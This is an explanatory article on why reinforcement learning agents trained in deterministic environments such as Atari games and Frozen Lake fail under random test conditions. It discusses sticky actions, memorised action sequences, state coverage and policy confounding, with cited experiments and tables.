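# Zero-shot transfer in reinforcement learning from deterministic training environments to random test environments: why it fails and which methods help

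## Training without randomness, testing with it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers often train agents in deterministic environments, which always start the same way and where each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu point out in *STORI* (2025) that most of the widely used benchmarks, including the Atari video games, are deterministic or nearly so.

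Real settings are rarely deterministic. A warehouse robot may find the shelves in new places each morning. This is layout randomness, where the starting arrangement varies between episodes (single runs of the task) but the rules of the world stay fixed. The robot's wheels may also slip on a wet floor. This is transition randomness, where the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so the rules differ from those of the training environment. The problem of zero-shot transfer from deterministic to random environments is how well an agent trained without either kind of randomness copes with it, with no further learning.

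### States, actions and Q-values

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, defines it by five parts:

- S, the set of states the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- P, the transition function, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
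- R, the reward for each transition;
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts against a present one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many definitions include a sixth part, the distribution p₀ of the starting state. It is useful here because it separates randomness in the layout, described by p₀, from randomness in the transitions, described by P. In a deterministic environment, p₀ assigns probability 1 to one state, and every transition probability is 0 or 1.

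The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a grid game in the Gymnasium software library, is small enough to follow by hand. Here is its 4×4 map, with S for the start, F for frozen squares, H for holes and G for the goal:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The state is the number of the player's square, and the actions are moves left, down, right and up. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping into a hole also ends the episode but gives no reward. A switch makes the ice slippery, and when it is off the player always moves in the intended direction. On slippery ice, the player by default moves in the intended direction or either of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3.

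A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows the best policy's Q-values can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

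Q-learning is a method for estimating those values from experience. After each step the agent updates one entry in its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state s′. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. Suppose the ice is not slippery, all values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the agent steps right from the square beside the goal, the value of that move becomes 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. The second time it becomes 0.75, and it keeps rising towards 1. The move before it brings no reward, but its value rises towards 0.9 × 1. The reward spreads backwards in this way until the first move of the six-move route is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. *Learning to Play* notes that these estimates provably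 converge to the correct values if the agent samples the state-action pairs often enough.

One six-move route begins with two steps down, and the second passes a hole on the right. In training, that step was safe and had a value of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. When the ice is made slippery for testing, the same step ends in the hole one time in three. The stored value is now wrong, and nothing at test time corrects it. The agent will also often leave its route, since all six moves go as intended in only one of every 729 episodes on average.

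### Chance in the agent and chance in the environment

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. A common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. This makes the choice of action random, but the environment still responds to each action in only one way. When an exploring agent tries to step sideways on the non-slippery lake, it always gets the result of a sideways step. On slippery ice, it can try to step down and slip sideways instead. Exploration therefore spreads the agent's experience over more states but gives it no data on slips.

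The effect of exploration on the learned values depends on the algorithm. Q-learning uses the maximum value over next actions, so it estimates each state's value as if the agent will act perfectly from there on. SARSA, a related method, instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates account for the reward lost to the agent's own random steps.

In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated the environment's randomness from four other sources of randomness: the agent's random choices, the initial weights of its neural network, the random draws of stored experience it learns from, and the arithmetic of graphics processors. They also pointed out that an agent that always takes its top-rated action will play 100 identical episodes of a deterministic Atari game. To test their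 agents under varied conditions, they had to start each of the 100 episodes from a different state.

An environment can be random in its starting layout, the effects of the agent's actions, the behaviour of other objects, or what the agent observes. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, give each of these its own formula or include it in a broader one, and they also cover noise in the reward and in the policy's parameters. They note that random starting states don't hamper learning and often help it, because they widen exploration. Random transitions cause more trouble, because an agent that has a few lucky outcomes early on can spend much of its later training unlearning what it learned from them.

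STORI is a benchmark that adds randomness of several types to four Atari games. Type 0 is a fully deterministic game whose internal variables the agent can read. In Type 1 the environment sometimes executes a different action from the one the agent chose. If C(ã | a) is the probability that action ã happens when the agent chooses a, the new transition function is

P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ C(ã | a) P(s′ | s, ã), summed over all actions ã.

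The slippery lake fits this formula, and sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action, fit it loosely. Type 2.1 covers random events that do not depend on the agent's action. Type 2.2 covers rules that drift or switch over time. Type 3.1 is the ordinary Atari game, in which the agent sees the screen and must infer the underlying state. In Type 3.2, part of that state is hidden altogether. The scheme has no type for random starting layouts, the first row of this table.

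| Where chance enters | Part of the model that changes | STORI type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting layout | Starting distribution p₀ | none | The holes in the lake are in new places each episode |
| Effect of the agent's actions | Transition function P | 1 | A random action replaces the chosen one with probability 0.3 |
| Behaviour of other objects | Transition function P | 2.1 | A block in the game Breakout survives a hit with probability 0.25 |
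| What the agent observes | Observations only | 3.2 | Half the Breakout screen is hidden 75% of the time |

The second and third rows are both transition randomness. The fourth, layout randomness, leaves the rules unchanged, but it can make any of the others look worse than it is. In *Frozen Lake*, for example, the software can generate random maps that always have a path to the goal, and a programmer could load a new one for every episode. The agent observes only the number of its square, not the holes. To the agent, the same move from the same square sometimes leads to ice and sometimes to water, as if the rules were random. Layout randomness leaves the rules unchanged only if the layout counts as part of the state, and a policy can exploit this only if the agent observes the layout.

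### Zero-shot transfer

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines zero-shot transfer in terms of contexts. A context is the part of the state that stays fixed throughout an episode and determines which version of the environment the agent faces, such as a level number, random seed or list of parameters. The agent trains for a limited number of steps on a set of training contexts. The aim is to maximize expected reward on a set of test contexts, without training on them or using data from them. During testing, the policy may use its memory of the current episode but may not carry over what it learned to the next one.

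In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the usual procedure is to train for 25 million steps on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels. Training on a single layout is the extreme case. Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark built purely on generated levels that uses this setup, which they attribute to its difficulty.

Kirk and colleagues do not count a simulator's random seed as part of the context, because nobody controls the seed in the real world. If the seed did count, one could call the slippery lake a large collection of deterministic lakes, each with its own seed as context, since fixing the seed fixes every slip in advance. Another reason to separate layout from transition randomness is that an agent can look at a layout before it moves but cannot look at its future slips.

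Two related fields, fine-tuning and meta-learning, let an agent keep learning in the test environment. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a robot cook. Under fine-tuning, the robot trains in one kitchen and then trains more in its owner's kitchen. Under meta-learning, it trains in many kitchens to learn how to adapt quickly to a new one, then uses its first attempts there to adapt. In zero-shot transfer, the robot gets no practice in the new kitchen, and its performance counts from the first meal.

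The term "zero-shot reinforcement learning" has another, increasingly common meaning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses it for agents that must act on a new reward function immediately, without fine-tuning or planning, while the states, actions, transitions and starting distribution stay the same. This is nearly the reverse of the present problem, in which the reward stays the same and the starting distribution or the transitions change. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) covers both and illustrates the difference with a smart thermostat trained to hold a building at 22°C. The task changes if the thermostat must now hold that building at 18°C, whereas the dynamics change if it must hold a different building at 22°C.

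### Performance drop and transfer gap

A natural way to measure failure is to compare an agent's score before and after the move. Write D for the deterministic environment and N for the random one. Let πD be the policy trained in D and πN the policy trained in N, and let J(π, E) be the average total reward of policy π in environment E. Then

performance drop = J(πD, D) − J(πD, N)

transfer gap = J(πN, N) − J(πD, N)

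The performance drop measures how much worse an agent scores in the test environment than in the training environment. The transfer gap compares that agent with another that was trained with the randomness, scoring both in the test environment. It shows how much the first agent would have gained from training with the randomness, which is what matters to someone choosing how to train. The two measures can differ widely, as some invented scores show.

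| Case | πD in D | πD in N | πN in N | Performance drop | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 52 | 40 | −8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 45 |

The first three agents lose the same 40 points. Only in case 1 is deterministic training to blame for most of the loss. In case 2 an agent trained in the random environment does no better there, and in case 3 it does worse. Adding and subtracting J(πN, N) shows why the measures diverge:

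performance drop = [ J(πD, D) − J(πN, N) ] + transfer gap

The bracket compares two agents that each play in the environment they trained in. It is large when the random environment is harder for any agent, as it is on the lake. Without slips, a trained agent reaches the goal every time. With slips at the default setting, the transition probabilities of the 4×4 map limit even a perfect policy with unlimited time to a success rate of 14/17, about 82%. One square in the second row lies between two holes, and every action there risks falling into one. A policy can avoid ever slipping onto that square, but only by making moves that risk a fall from another square. The first 18 percentage points of any drop on this map are therefore not evidence against the training.

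Case 4 shows the opposite problem. The agent has learned almost nothing, so it has almost no performance to lose and its drop is zero. Kirk and colleagues, who call the performance drop the "generalisation gap", give this as a reason to report it only alongside the test score. The transfer gap also has a weakness, because it depends on how well the comparison agent learned. If πN were the best possible policy in N, the gap could never be negative, so a negative gap means that training in the random environment failed to find the best policy there. All these scores are also averages, which can hide how much performance varies between episodes. Flageat and colleagues imagine one robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs on the other days, and another that cooks a decent breakfast every day. Both can have the same average score.

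Barsainyan and colleagues trained two algorithms, DreamerV3 and STORM, each of which learns a predictive model of the game as well as a policy. They trained them from scratch in every variant of the game for 100,000 steps, with three runs per variant. They tested each agent in the variant it had trained in, so their results measure learning under randomness rather than transfer. In Breakout, DreamerV3 averaged 60.7 in the ordinary game, 8.7 when random actions sometimes replaced its own, and 13.8 when blocks sometimes survived a hit. STORM averaged 24.2, 9.2 and 16.4 in the same three variants. These scores estimate J(πD, D) and J(πN, N), with the ordinary game standing in for D. The study does not report the third score, J(πD, N), for the agent trained in the ordinary game and tested in the random variants, which is needed to calculate both the drop and the gap.

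In a separate experiment on another of the games, BankHeist, the learned models hardly captured the randomness they were trained in, which is one reason learning suffers. When the game occasionally moved the player to a different city at random, the variance of the true game states rose by about 300, while the variance the models predicted rose by roughly 0.01 or less.

One result in the benchmark also suggests that randomness doesn't always make a game harder. In Gopher, where the player fills in holes to protect a row of carrots, one variant sometimes cancels both the filling of a hole and the reward for it. DreamerV3 averaged 11,334 in this variant and 3,235 in the ordinary game, though the variant's spread across runs was larger than its average. Barsainyan and colleagues suspect that the agent had found a way to benefit from the cancellations.

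## Memorised action sequences

The simplest thing an agent can learn in a deterministic environment is a list of moves. On the lake without slips, the list "down, down, right, right, down, right" reaches the goal every time. Such a list is an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that does not depend on what the agent observes, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on the current observation.

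In a deterministic environment, no closed-loop policy can beat the best open-loop one. The state after t steps depends only on the t actions taken so far, so replaying the actions from a closed-loop policy's best episode gives the same score. The training reward therefore doesn't favour a policy that uses the screen over one that doesn't.

Random transitions disrupt a memorised action sequence. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each step has an independent 0.05 chance of going wrong. The chance that every step goes as planned is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and more than half of all episodes have left the plan by step 14. A single wrong move may do no harm, so the success rate can be higher than 0.6%. But an open-loop policy cannot recover from a move that does matter, because it keeps issuing actions meant for states it is no longer in. A closed-loop policy meets the same disturbances but can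 choose its next action for the state it has reached. How good that action is depends partly on coverage, the share of the state-action pairs needed at test time that the agent met in training.

### Agents that memorised Atari games

The Atari 2600 console had no source of true randomness. As Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (2015), programmers often used a pseudo-random number generator that advanced on every frame, including during the title screen. A person takes an unpredictable time to start playing, so the generator's state varies from game to game, but a program that always starts on the same frame gets the same game each time.

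Hausknecht and Stone tested two agents from earlier work, both produced by neuroevolution, which improves neural networks by mutation and selection. The memorising agent evolved on fully deterministic games. The randomised agent evolved on the same games, but with a 0.005 chance of taking a random action on each frame. It scored lower than the memorising agent when nothing was random. The test covered all 61 games that the software then supported, with three kinds of added randomness.

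Starting each game with between 0 and 499 idle frames changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. The idle frames also badly hurt the randomised agent's performance, so Hausknecht and Stone thought this method might be too harsh. Random actions disrupted the memorising agent even at a probability of 0.005 per frame, or one every 200 frames on average. At that rate, a 1,000-frame plan runs without a random action in only about 0.7% of episodes. Randomly repeating the agent's last action harmed the memorising agent at least as much, but had very little effect on the randomised agent.

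These agents had finished evolving before the test, so this is zero-shot transfer in the sense used here. The design also includes an agent that evolved under one of the test conditions, random actions at a rate of 0.005, which provides the comparison needed to measure a transfer gap. However, the results appear only as box plots of normalised scores, with one evaluation per game, so readers can't determine the gap for a particular game.

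Standard deep reinforcement learning can produce memorised action sequences, as can cruder methods such as neuroevolution. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) examined neural networks that a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm had trained on seven deterministic Atari games. They converted each network into a finite-state machine, a diagram in which every state has an action and arrows lead to the next state. At a "decision point", the arrow to follow depends on what is on the screen. They then deleted the alternative arrows one by one, keeping each deletion that did not noticeably lower the score.

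In all seven games, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score. One machine for Space Invaders went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. In Pong, one machine made a single choice that looked meaningful, once per round, based on pixels around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts each round in one of two almost identical positions, and the network had learned a separate routine for each, although one routine was enough to win every point. A human observer would probably mistake this choice for strategy.

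The networks did use the screen, then, but they didn't need to. Danesh and colleagues got quite different results in three control tasks with randomness. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole from a random starting position, two decision points remained after pruning. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, 184 of 195 remained in one machine. The pruning tests show that a perfect score in deterministic Pong is not evidence that a network has learned to respond to the ball. They don't show how the unpruned Atari networks would cope with new randomness, because they took place in the networks' training environments.

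### The Brute

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, took memorisation to its extreme with an algorithm called the Brute. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is the software through which most researchers run Atari games. The Brute treats the entire history of an episode, meaning every action and observation so far, as the current state. It stores these histories in a tree whose root is the start of the game, and learns as follows:

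1. It plays an episode by following the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for something better. These random actions become rarer at points it has passed many times.
2. If the random action leads to a new history, it adds a new branch to the tree.
3. When the episode ends, it works backwards from the last step to the root and updates the value of each action it took.
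4. It starts the next episode from the root with the updated values.

In a deterministic game the update in step 3 is

q(h, a) ← r + max q(h′, b), with the maximum over all actions b.

Here h is the history before action a, r is the reward, and h′ is the history afterwards. An action the Brute has never tried has a value of minus infinity, so q(h, a) is the highest score it has obtained from that point on. Suppose its best episode scores 200 points, and a random action at step 60 leads to one that scores 260. The backward pass carries the new total to the root, and the next episode replays the 260-point sequence until the Brute takes another random action. It needs to visit each branch only once, because the same actions always produce the same result.

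Q-learning on the lake uses one set of Q-values for a square, whichever route led there. The Brute keeps routes separate even if they lead to identical screens, so what it learns on one branch is of no use on another. For random environments, Machado and colleagues had it count how often each outcome followed each action and average over the outcomes. It still fails, because the chance of seeing a particular history again shrinks exponentially with its length, and after a few disturbances the Brute is nearly always on a branch it has never visited.

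The Brute works surprisingly well in deterministic games. Machado and colleagues report that, in an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. In their own test on five games, it beat the learning methods in two, Asterix and Space Invaders. It did worst in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, scoring 1.1 against about 32 for the learning methods. Yet an open-loop policy can play Freeway. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) describes a trained network that plays it by pressing Up at every step. The Brute's low score was more likely due to its search, since it has to find a good sequence by chance before it can memorise it.

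### Sticky actions

To catch algorithms like the Brute, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the action Aₜ that the game receives is

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

The stickiness, ς, is set to 0.25. The draw happens on every frame, so a new action may start late but seldom fails to start at all. *Revisiting the ALE*, the journal version of the article, gives the probability of exactly k repeats before the new action begins as ςᵏ(1 − ς). The new action therefore starts on time 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, in games that run at 60 frames a second. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest setting at which human testers could not feel any lag.

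A person playing by eye would not notice such delays, but they ruin a recorded action sequence. If a plan changes action 100 times, the chance that every change happens on the right frame is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. Sticky actions also let the agent choose a new action while the old one is repeating. In Q*bert, where a wrong jump sends the player off a pyramid, an agent that stops pressing just before the edge will probably stop in time. With a fixed random delay, the old action would continue until the delay ran out, whatever the agent did.

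Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods. One, DQN (deep Q-network), estimates Q-values from screen images with a neural network. The other combines a version of SARSA with hand-designed features that record the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 training episodes.

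| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky | SARSA, no randomness | SARSA, sticky | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

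With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and at least 62% in every other game. DQN lost 11% in Asterix, and its score changed by 3% or less in the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on SARSA, which lost between 10% and 19% in four of the five games. Each of SARSA's averages comes from 24 runs, and its losses in Asterix and Space Invaders are too large to attribute to chance. SARSA may have relied somewhat on determinism, or the games may just have become harder.

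Machado and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with sticky actions on from the start, and scored the agents while they were still learning. The table therefore doesn't measure transfer. As in the STORI experiments, it lacks J(πD, N), the score of agents trained without randomness and then tested with it.

The table therefore shows that the Brute depends on determinism to learn, while DQN does not. The score of a DQN agent trained in deterministic Asterix may well collapse when the agent is tested with sticky actions, even though DQN learns well when it trains with them. This possibility is worth taking seriously because training without randomness left the networks that Danesh and colleagues examined with policies that did not really need the screen.

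*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared DQN and Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, both with and without sticky actions. Scores were usually lower with sticky actions, though Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow scored higher than DQN in both conditions. The same caution applies to these results, because they are also learning curves, each from agents training in the condition shown.

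Castro and colleagues also found that the ranking of four agents on Seaquest changed when they replaced each agent's published settings with a common set that included sticky actions. C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, while IQN led under the common ones. The common settings also changed the exploration rates and the rule for ending an episode, so sticky actions may not be the cause.

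Open-loop policies aren't fragile in every setting. Hausknecht and Stone point out that repeated actions have no effect on a policy that always selects the same action, such as holding Up in Freeway. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made simulated robots walk by driving their joints with simple oscillators, which repeat a rhythm without reading any sensors. The oscillators performed respectably in five environments. They also lost less performance than deep reinforcement learning when sensors were noisy or failed, as expected of a policy that doesn't use observations. These sensor tests don't show how well the oscillators handle disturbances to the robot's movements.

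### Why random starts are not enough

A simpler remedy than sticky actions is to vary only the start of the game, usually by beginning each episode with a random number of idle actions (no-ops), often up to 30. This is layout randomness, since enemies and other objects are in different places when play begins. Another method starts the agent from a random point in a recorded human game.

Either method defeats an agent that has memorised a single sequence from a single start. Hausknecht and Stone's memorising agent failed this way, having never seen a delayed start before the test. But if training also includes random starts, the agent can memorise one sequence for each. With 0 to 30 idle actions, there are at most 31 starting states. The agent needs to recognise which one it is in, perhaps from the first screen, and can then play the matching sequence undisturbed. Finding 31 good sequences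 takes more training than finding one, but the agent still does not have to react to later events. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts. In Freeway, idle starts have no effect.

Whether a policy can rely on memorised action sequences depends partly on the number and variety of starting positions. CartPole is random only in its starting position, yet the policies that Danesh and colleagues examined there kept decision points that depended on the pole's angle and speed. The starting positions vary continuously, and the pole soon falls if the cart makes the wrong moves, so a short list of sequences is not enough. Random transitions may not fully prevent memorisation. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with added randomness, the networks passed through largely separate series of states in different episodes. They suggest that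 their method may not have been good enough to find the common structure, or that the networks may store a great many sequences and switch to the one that best fits the latest observation.

Machado and colleagues weighed sticky actions against several alternatives.

| Method | What varies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Idle starts | Number of idle actions before play | The rest of the episode is deterministic |
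| Human starts | Point in a recorded human game | The rest is deterministic, and scores from different starts are not comparable |
| Random actions | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | One bad move can be fatal, as at the edge in Q*bert |
| Random frame skips | Number of frames each action lasts | The agent cannot react until the action ends |
| Communication delays | Time an action takes to reach the game | Results differ between computers |
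| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes continues | The agent has slightly less control throughout |

### Current practice in Atari research

Sticky actions became the official recommendation, but not every paper adopted them. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used the 0.25 setting in all its experiments, and Dopamine uses it by default. *First return, then explore* (2020), the paper on the exploration method Go-Explore, combined sticky actions with idle starts because many recent papers still used idle starts.

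The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, which documents the current ALE, lists two registered versions of each game, one with sticky actions and one without. Names ending in "v5" have a repeat probability of 0.25, and names ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" have a probability of 0. The page describes the version without sticky actions as the most popular. EnvPool, a separate library for running these games, sets the probability to 0 by default.

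Papers from 2025 and 2026 are just as divided. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) both used sticky actions across 57 games, and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combined them with up to 30 idle actions. Idle starts are common in work on Atari-100K, a benchmark that limits training to 100,000 steps. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) used up to 30 idle actions there. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) added them for one of its systems to stop test episodes from repeating one another.

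Some papers run experiments both with and without sticky actions. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for Pong and Freeway, but ran Breakout only without them. Its table of settings lists the opponent in the Pong runs without sticky actions as "reactive". A reactive opponent does not prevent memorisation if it always reacts in the same way, and the open-loop policies of Danesh and colleagues beat the Pong opponent 21 to 0.

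An environment's name doesn't reliably show whether it uses sticky actions, so a reader has to find the repeat probability itself to know whether an Atari agent could have succeeded by memorising. *OPTS-TTPO* lists its sticky-action results under "NoFrameskip-v4" names, which have no sticky actions by default. *ANO* (2026) used "v5" games with up to 30 idle actions, but ran them through EnvPool, where the repeat probability is 0 by default.

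## Situations the agent never met in training

A closed-loop policy can react to a slip, but it will react well only if training covered the state the agent ends up in. In a deterministic environment, an agent that nearly always takes its top-rated action repeats almost the same episode. It learns a small set of states thoroughly and the rest barely at all, and a single random event in testing can put it outside that set.

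### Off the usual route

Suppose an agent has practised only the six-move route across the lake, which uses six of the eleven squares on which the player can stand and act. On slippery ice, its first move, down, has a one-in-three chance of taking it right instead, to a square it has never visited. Every Q-value there is still zero, so the four actions tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the agent moves left, which has a one-in-three chance of dropping it into the hole below. Moving up would have been safe, but the agent has learned nothing that favours it.

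On a lake this small, ε-greedy exploration would soon fill in the missing values, but it works less well for states far from the route. With ε at 0.05 and four actions, the agent makes one particular wrong move with probability 0.0125, and five particular wrong moves in a row about three times in ten billion. On slippery ice, five particular slips in a row happen once in 243 attempts. Low coverage therefore means that states the agent almost never reaches in training can come up regularly in testing.

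Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how an agent could reach them. The agent reaches on-policy states by following its own policy, off-policy states can be reached only by following some other policy, and unreachable states can't be reached from the training start by any policy. Slips on the lake lead to off-policy states, which the agent could have visited in training with more exploration. A new layout usually creates unreachable states, because no sequence of moves relocates a hole. Exploring the training environment can't reach these states, so a Q-table with one entry per state has no learned values for them.

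A neural network might still act well in a new state, since it can generalize from similar states in training. Witty and colleagues tested this in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along line segments. They trained a DQN agent from a fixed start, then tested it with one segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet in their leading example its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

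In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested agents in unfamiliar states without changing the rules. They trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, ten for each combination of four robots and four types of training. They let one agent take over in the middle of another's successful run. The first agent could carry on from that point without falling, so the state was recoverable. The table shows how often agents fell when they took over from others trained by the same algorithm. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from its latest episodes, while SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses old ones and gets a bonus for varied actions.

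| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, another agent's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six Humanoid agents visited and found that the six sets hardly overlapped. Each agent balanced by holding its upper body in its own posture, so an agent that took over from another had to correct that agent's posture. Ant has four legs and is hard to tip over, so unfamiliar states had little effect on its performance.

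Lan and colleagues also had SAC agents start some training episodes from states they had visited earlier. This cut the agents' failure rates by more than a factor of three in most settings, which supports the explanation that agents fail because they visit too few states in training.

One mistake often leads to others, because a poor action in an unfamiliar state tends to lead to another unfamiliar state. A simple model shows how much the agent's ability to recover matters. Suppose that at each step a disturbance pushes the agent out of familiar states with probability p, and that once outside, it returns with probability r per step. In the long run it spends a share p / (p + r) of its time outside. With p fixed at 0.05, that share is 9% if r is 0.5, 50% if r is 0.05, and 83% if r is 0.01. Deterministic training gives the agent little practice at recovering, since only its own exploration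 takes it off course.

### Cues that happen to go with reward

A neural network computes a value for any state, even one unlike those it saw in training, from the features that correlated with reward there. In a deterministic environment, many features can correlate with reward equally well.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) defines observational overfitting as reliance on parts of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. In its example, agents trained on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and earned reward for moving right. Maps of the pixels that influenced the network's choices highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds. An agent that could see only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 points. In a deterministic level, a trained agent can work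 out its position from the timer alone.

Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. On 11 new levels, the average score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The timer therefore hurt performance somewhat, but a gain of roughly 10% suggests it was not the main problem.

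A small example shows why training cannot correct this fault. Suppose an agent sees its position x and the time t, which are always equal in training, and chooses its action from the estimate

αx + (1 − α)t

Suppose an agent acts as if its position were αx + (1 − α)t, where x is its true position and t is the number of steps taken. In training x always equals t, so every value of α gives the same actions and the same score. If a stumble then delays the agent by ten steps, x is 60 when t is 70. With α = 1 the agent still acts correctly for position 60, but with α = 0 it acts as if it were at 70, and with α = 0.5 as if it were at 65. Song and colleagues analysed a version of this problem for linear policies. With a single training level, infinitely many policies achieve the best score. In the one-step case they analysed, gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot remove the dependence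 on irrelevant inputs. In their simulations, the performance drop grew roughly with the square root of the number of such inputs.

The timer comes with the game, but an agent's own habits can also create misleading cues. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this "policy confounding". In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour. The right goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, and each step costs 0.1. The failure develops as follows:

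1. Early in training the agent wanders, so it can be anywhere in the maze after either signal. It has to remember the colour.
2. It settles on the shortest routes, an upper path after green and a lower path after purple.
3. Its location now reveals the colour, so the network can stop using the signal without losing reward.
4. In testing, a patch of ice pushes the agent from one path to the other. It follows its new location to the wrong goal.

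PPO agents' test scores rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on fixed routes. DQN learns from a store of past experience, and it performed optimally in the icy maze when that store held 100,000 steps. With only 10,000 steps, its test score declined because the store soon held little except recent, nearly identical episodes. A Q-table would keep a separate entry for each combination of signal and location, so it could not merge different combinations, but it might have no useful value for one the agent had rarely met. The ice always pushes in a predictable direction, so this test shows the effect of leaving the usual route rather than of randomness itself.

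A cue such as the agent's location can be very reliable in training. In Suau (2025), *Breaking Habits*, an agent in a corridor must fetch a key from the left end and open a door at the right end. It sees its location and whether it has the key. Even if it takes the best action only half the time, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the square beside the door. If it takes the best action 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. Moving right from that square is then almost always correct, but an agent that learns to do so out of habit fails when a test starts it there without the key.

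Suau attributes part of the problem to the training signal. When the agent is beside the door, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so an algorithm that weights its updates by Q-values strengthens the move when it works and does nothing when it fails. Many algorithms instead use the "advantage", which is the Q-value minus the average value of all the states that the network treats as the same. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, moving right has an advantage of 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so each rare failure counts far more than each routine success.

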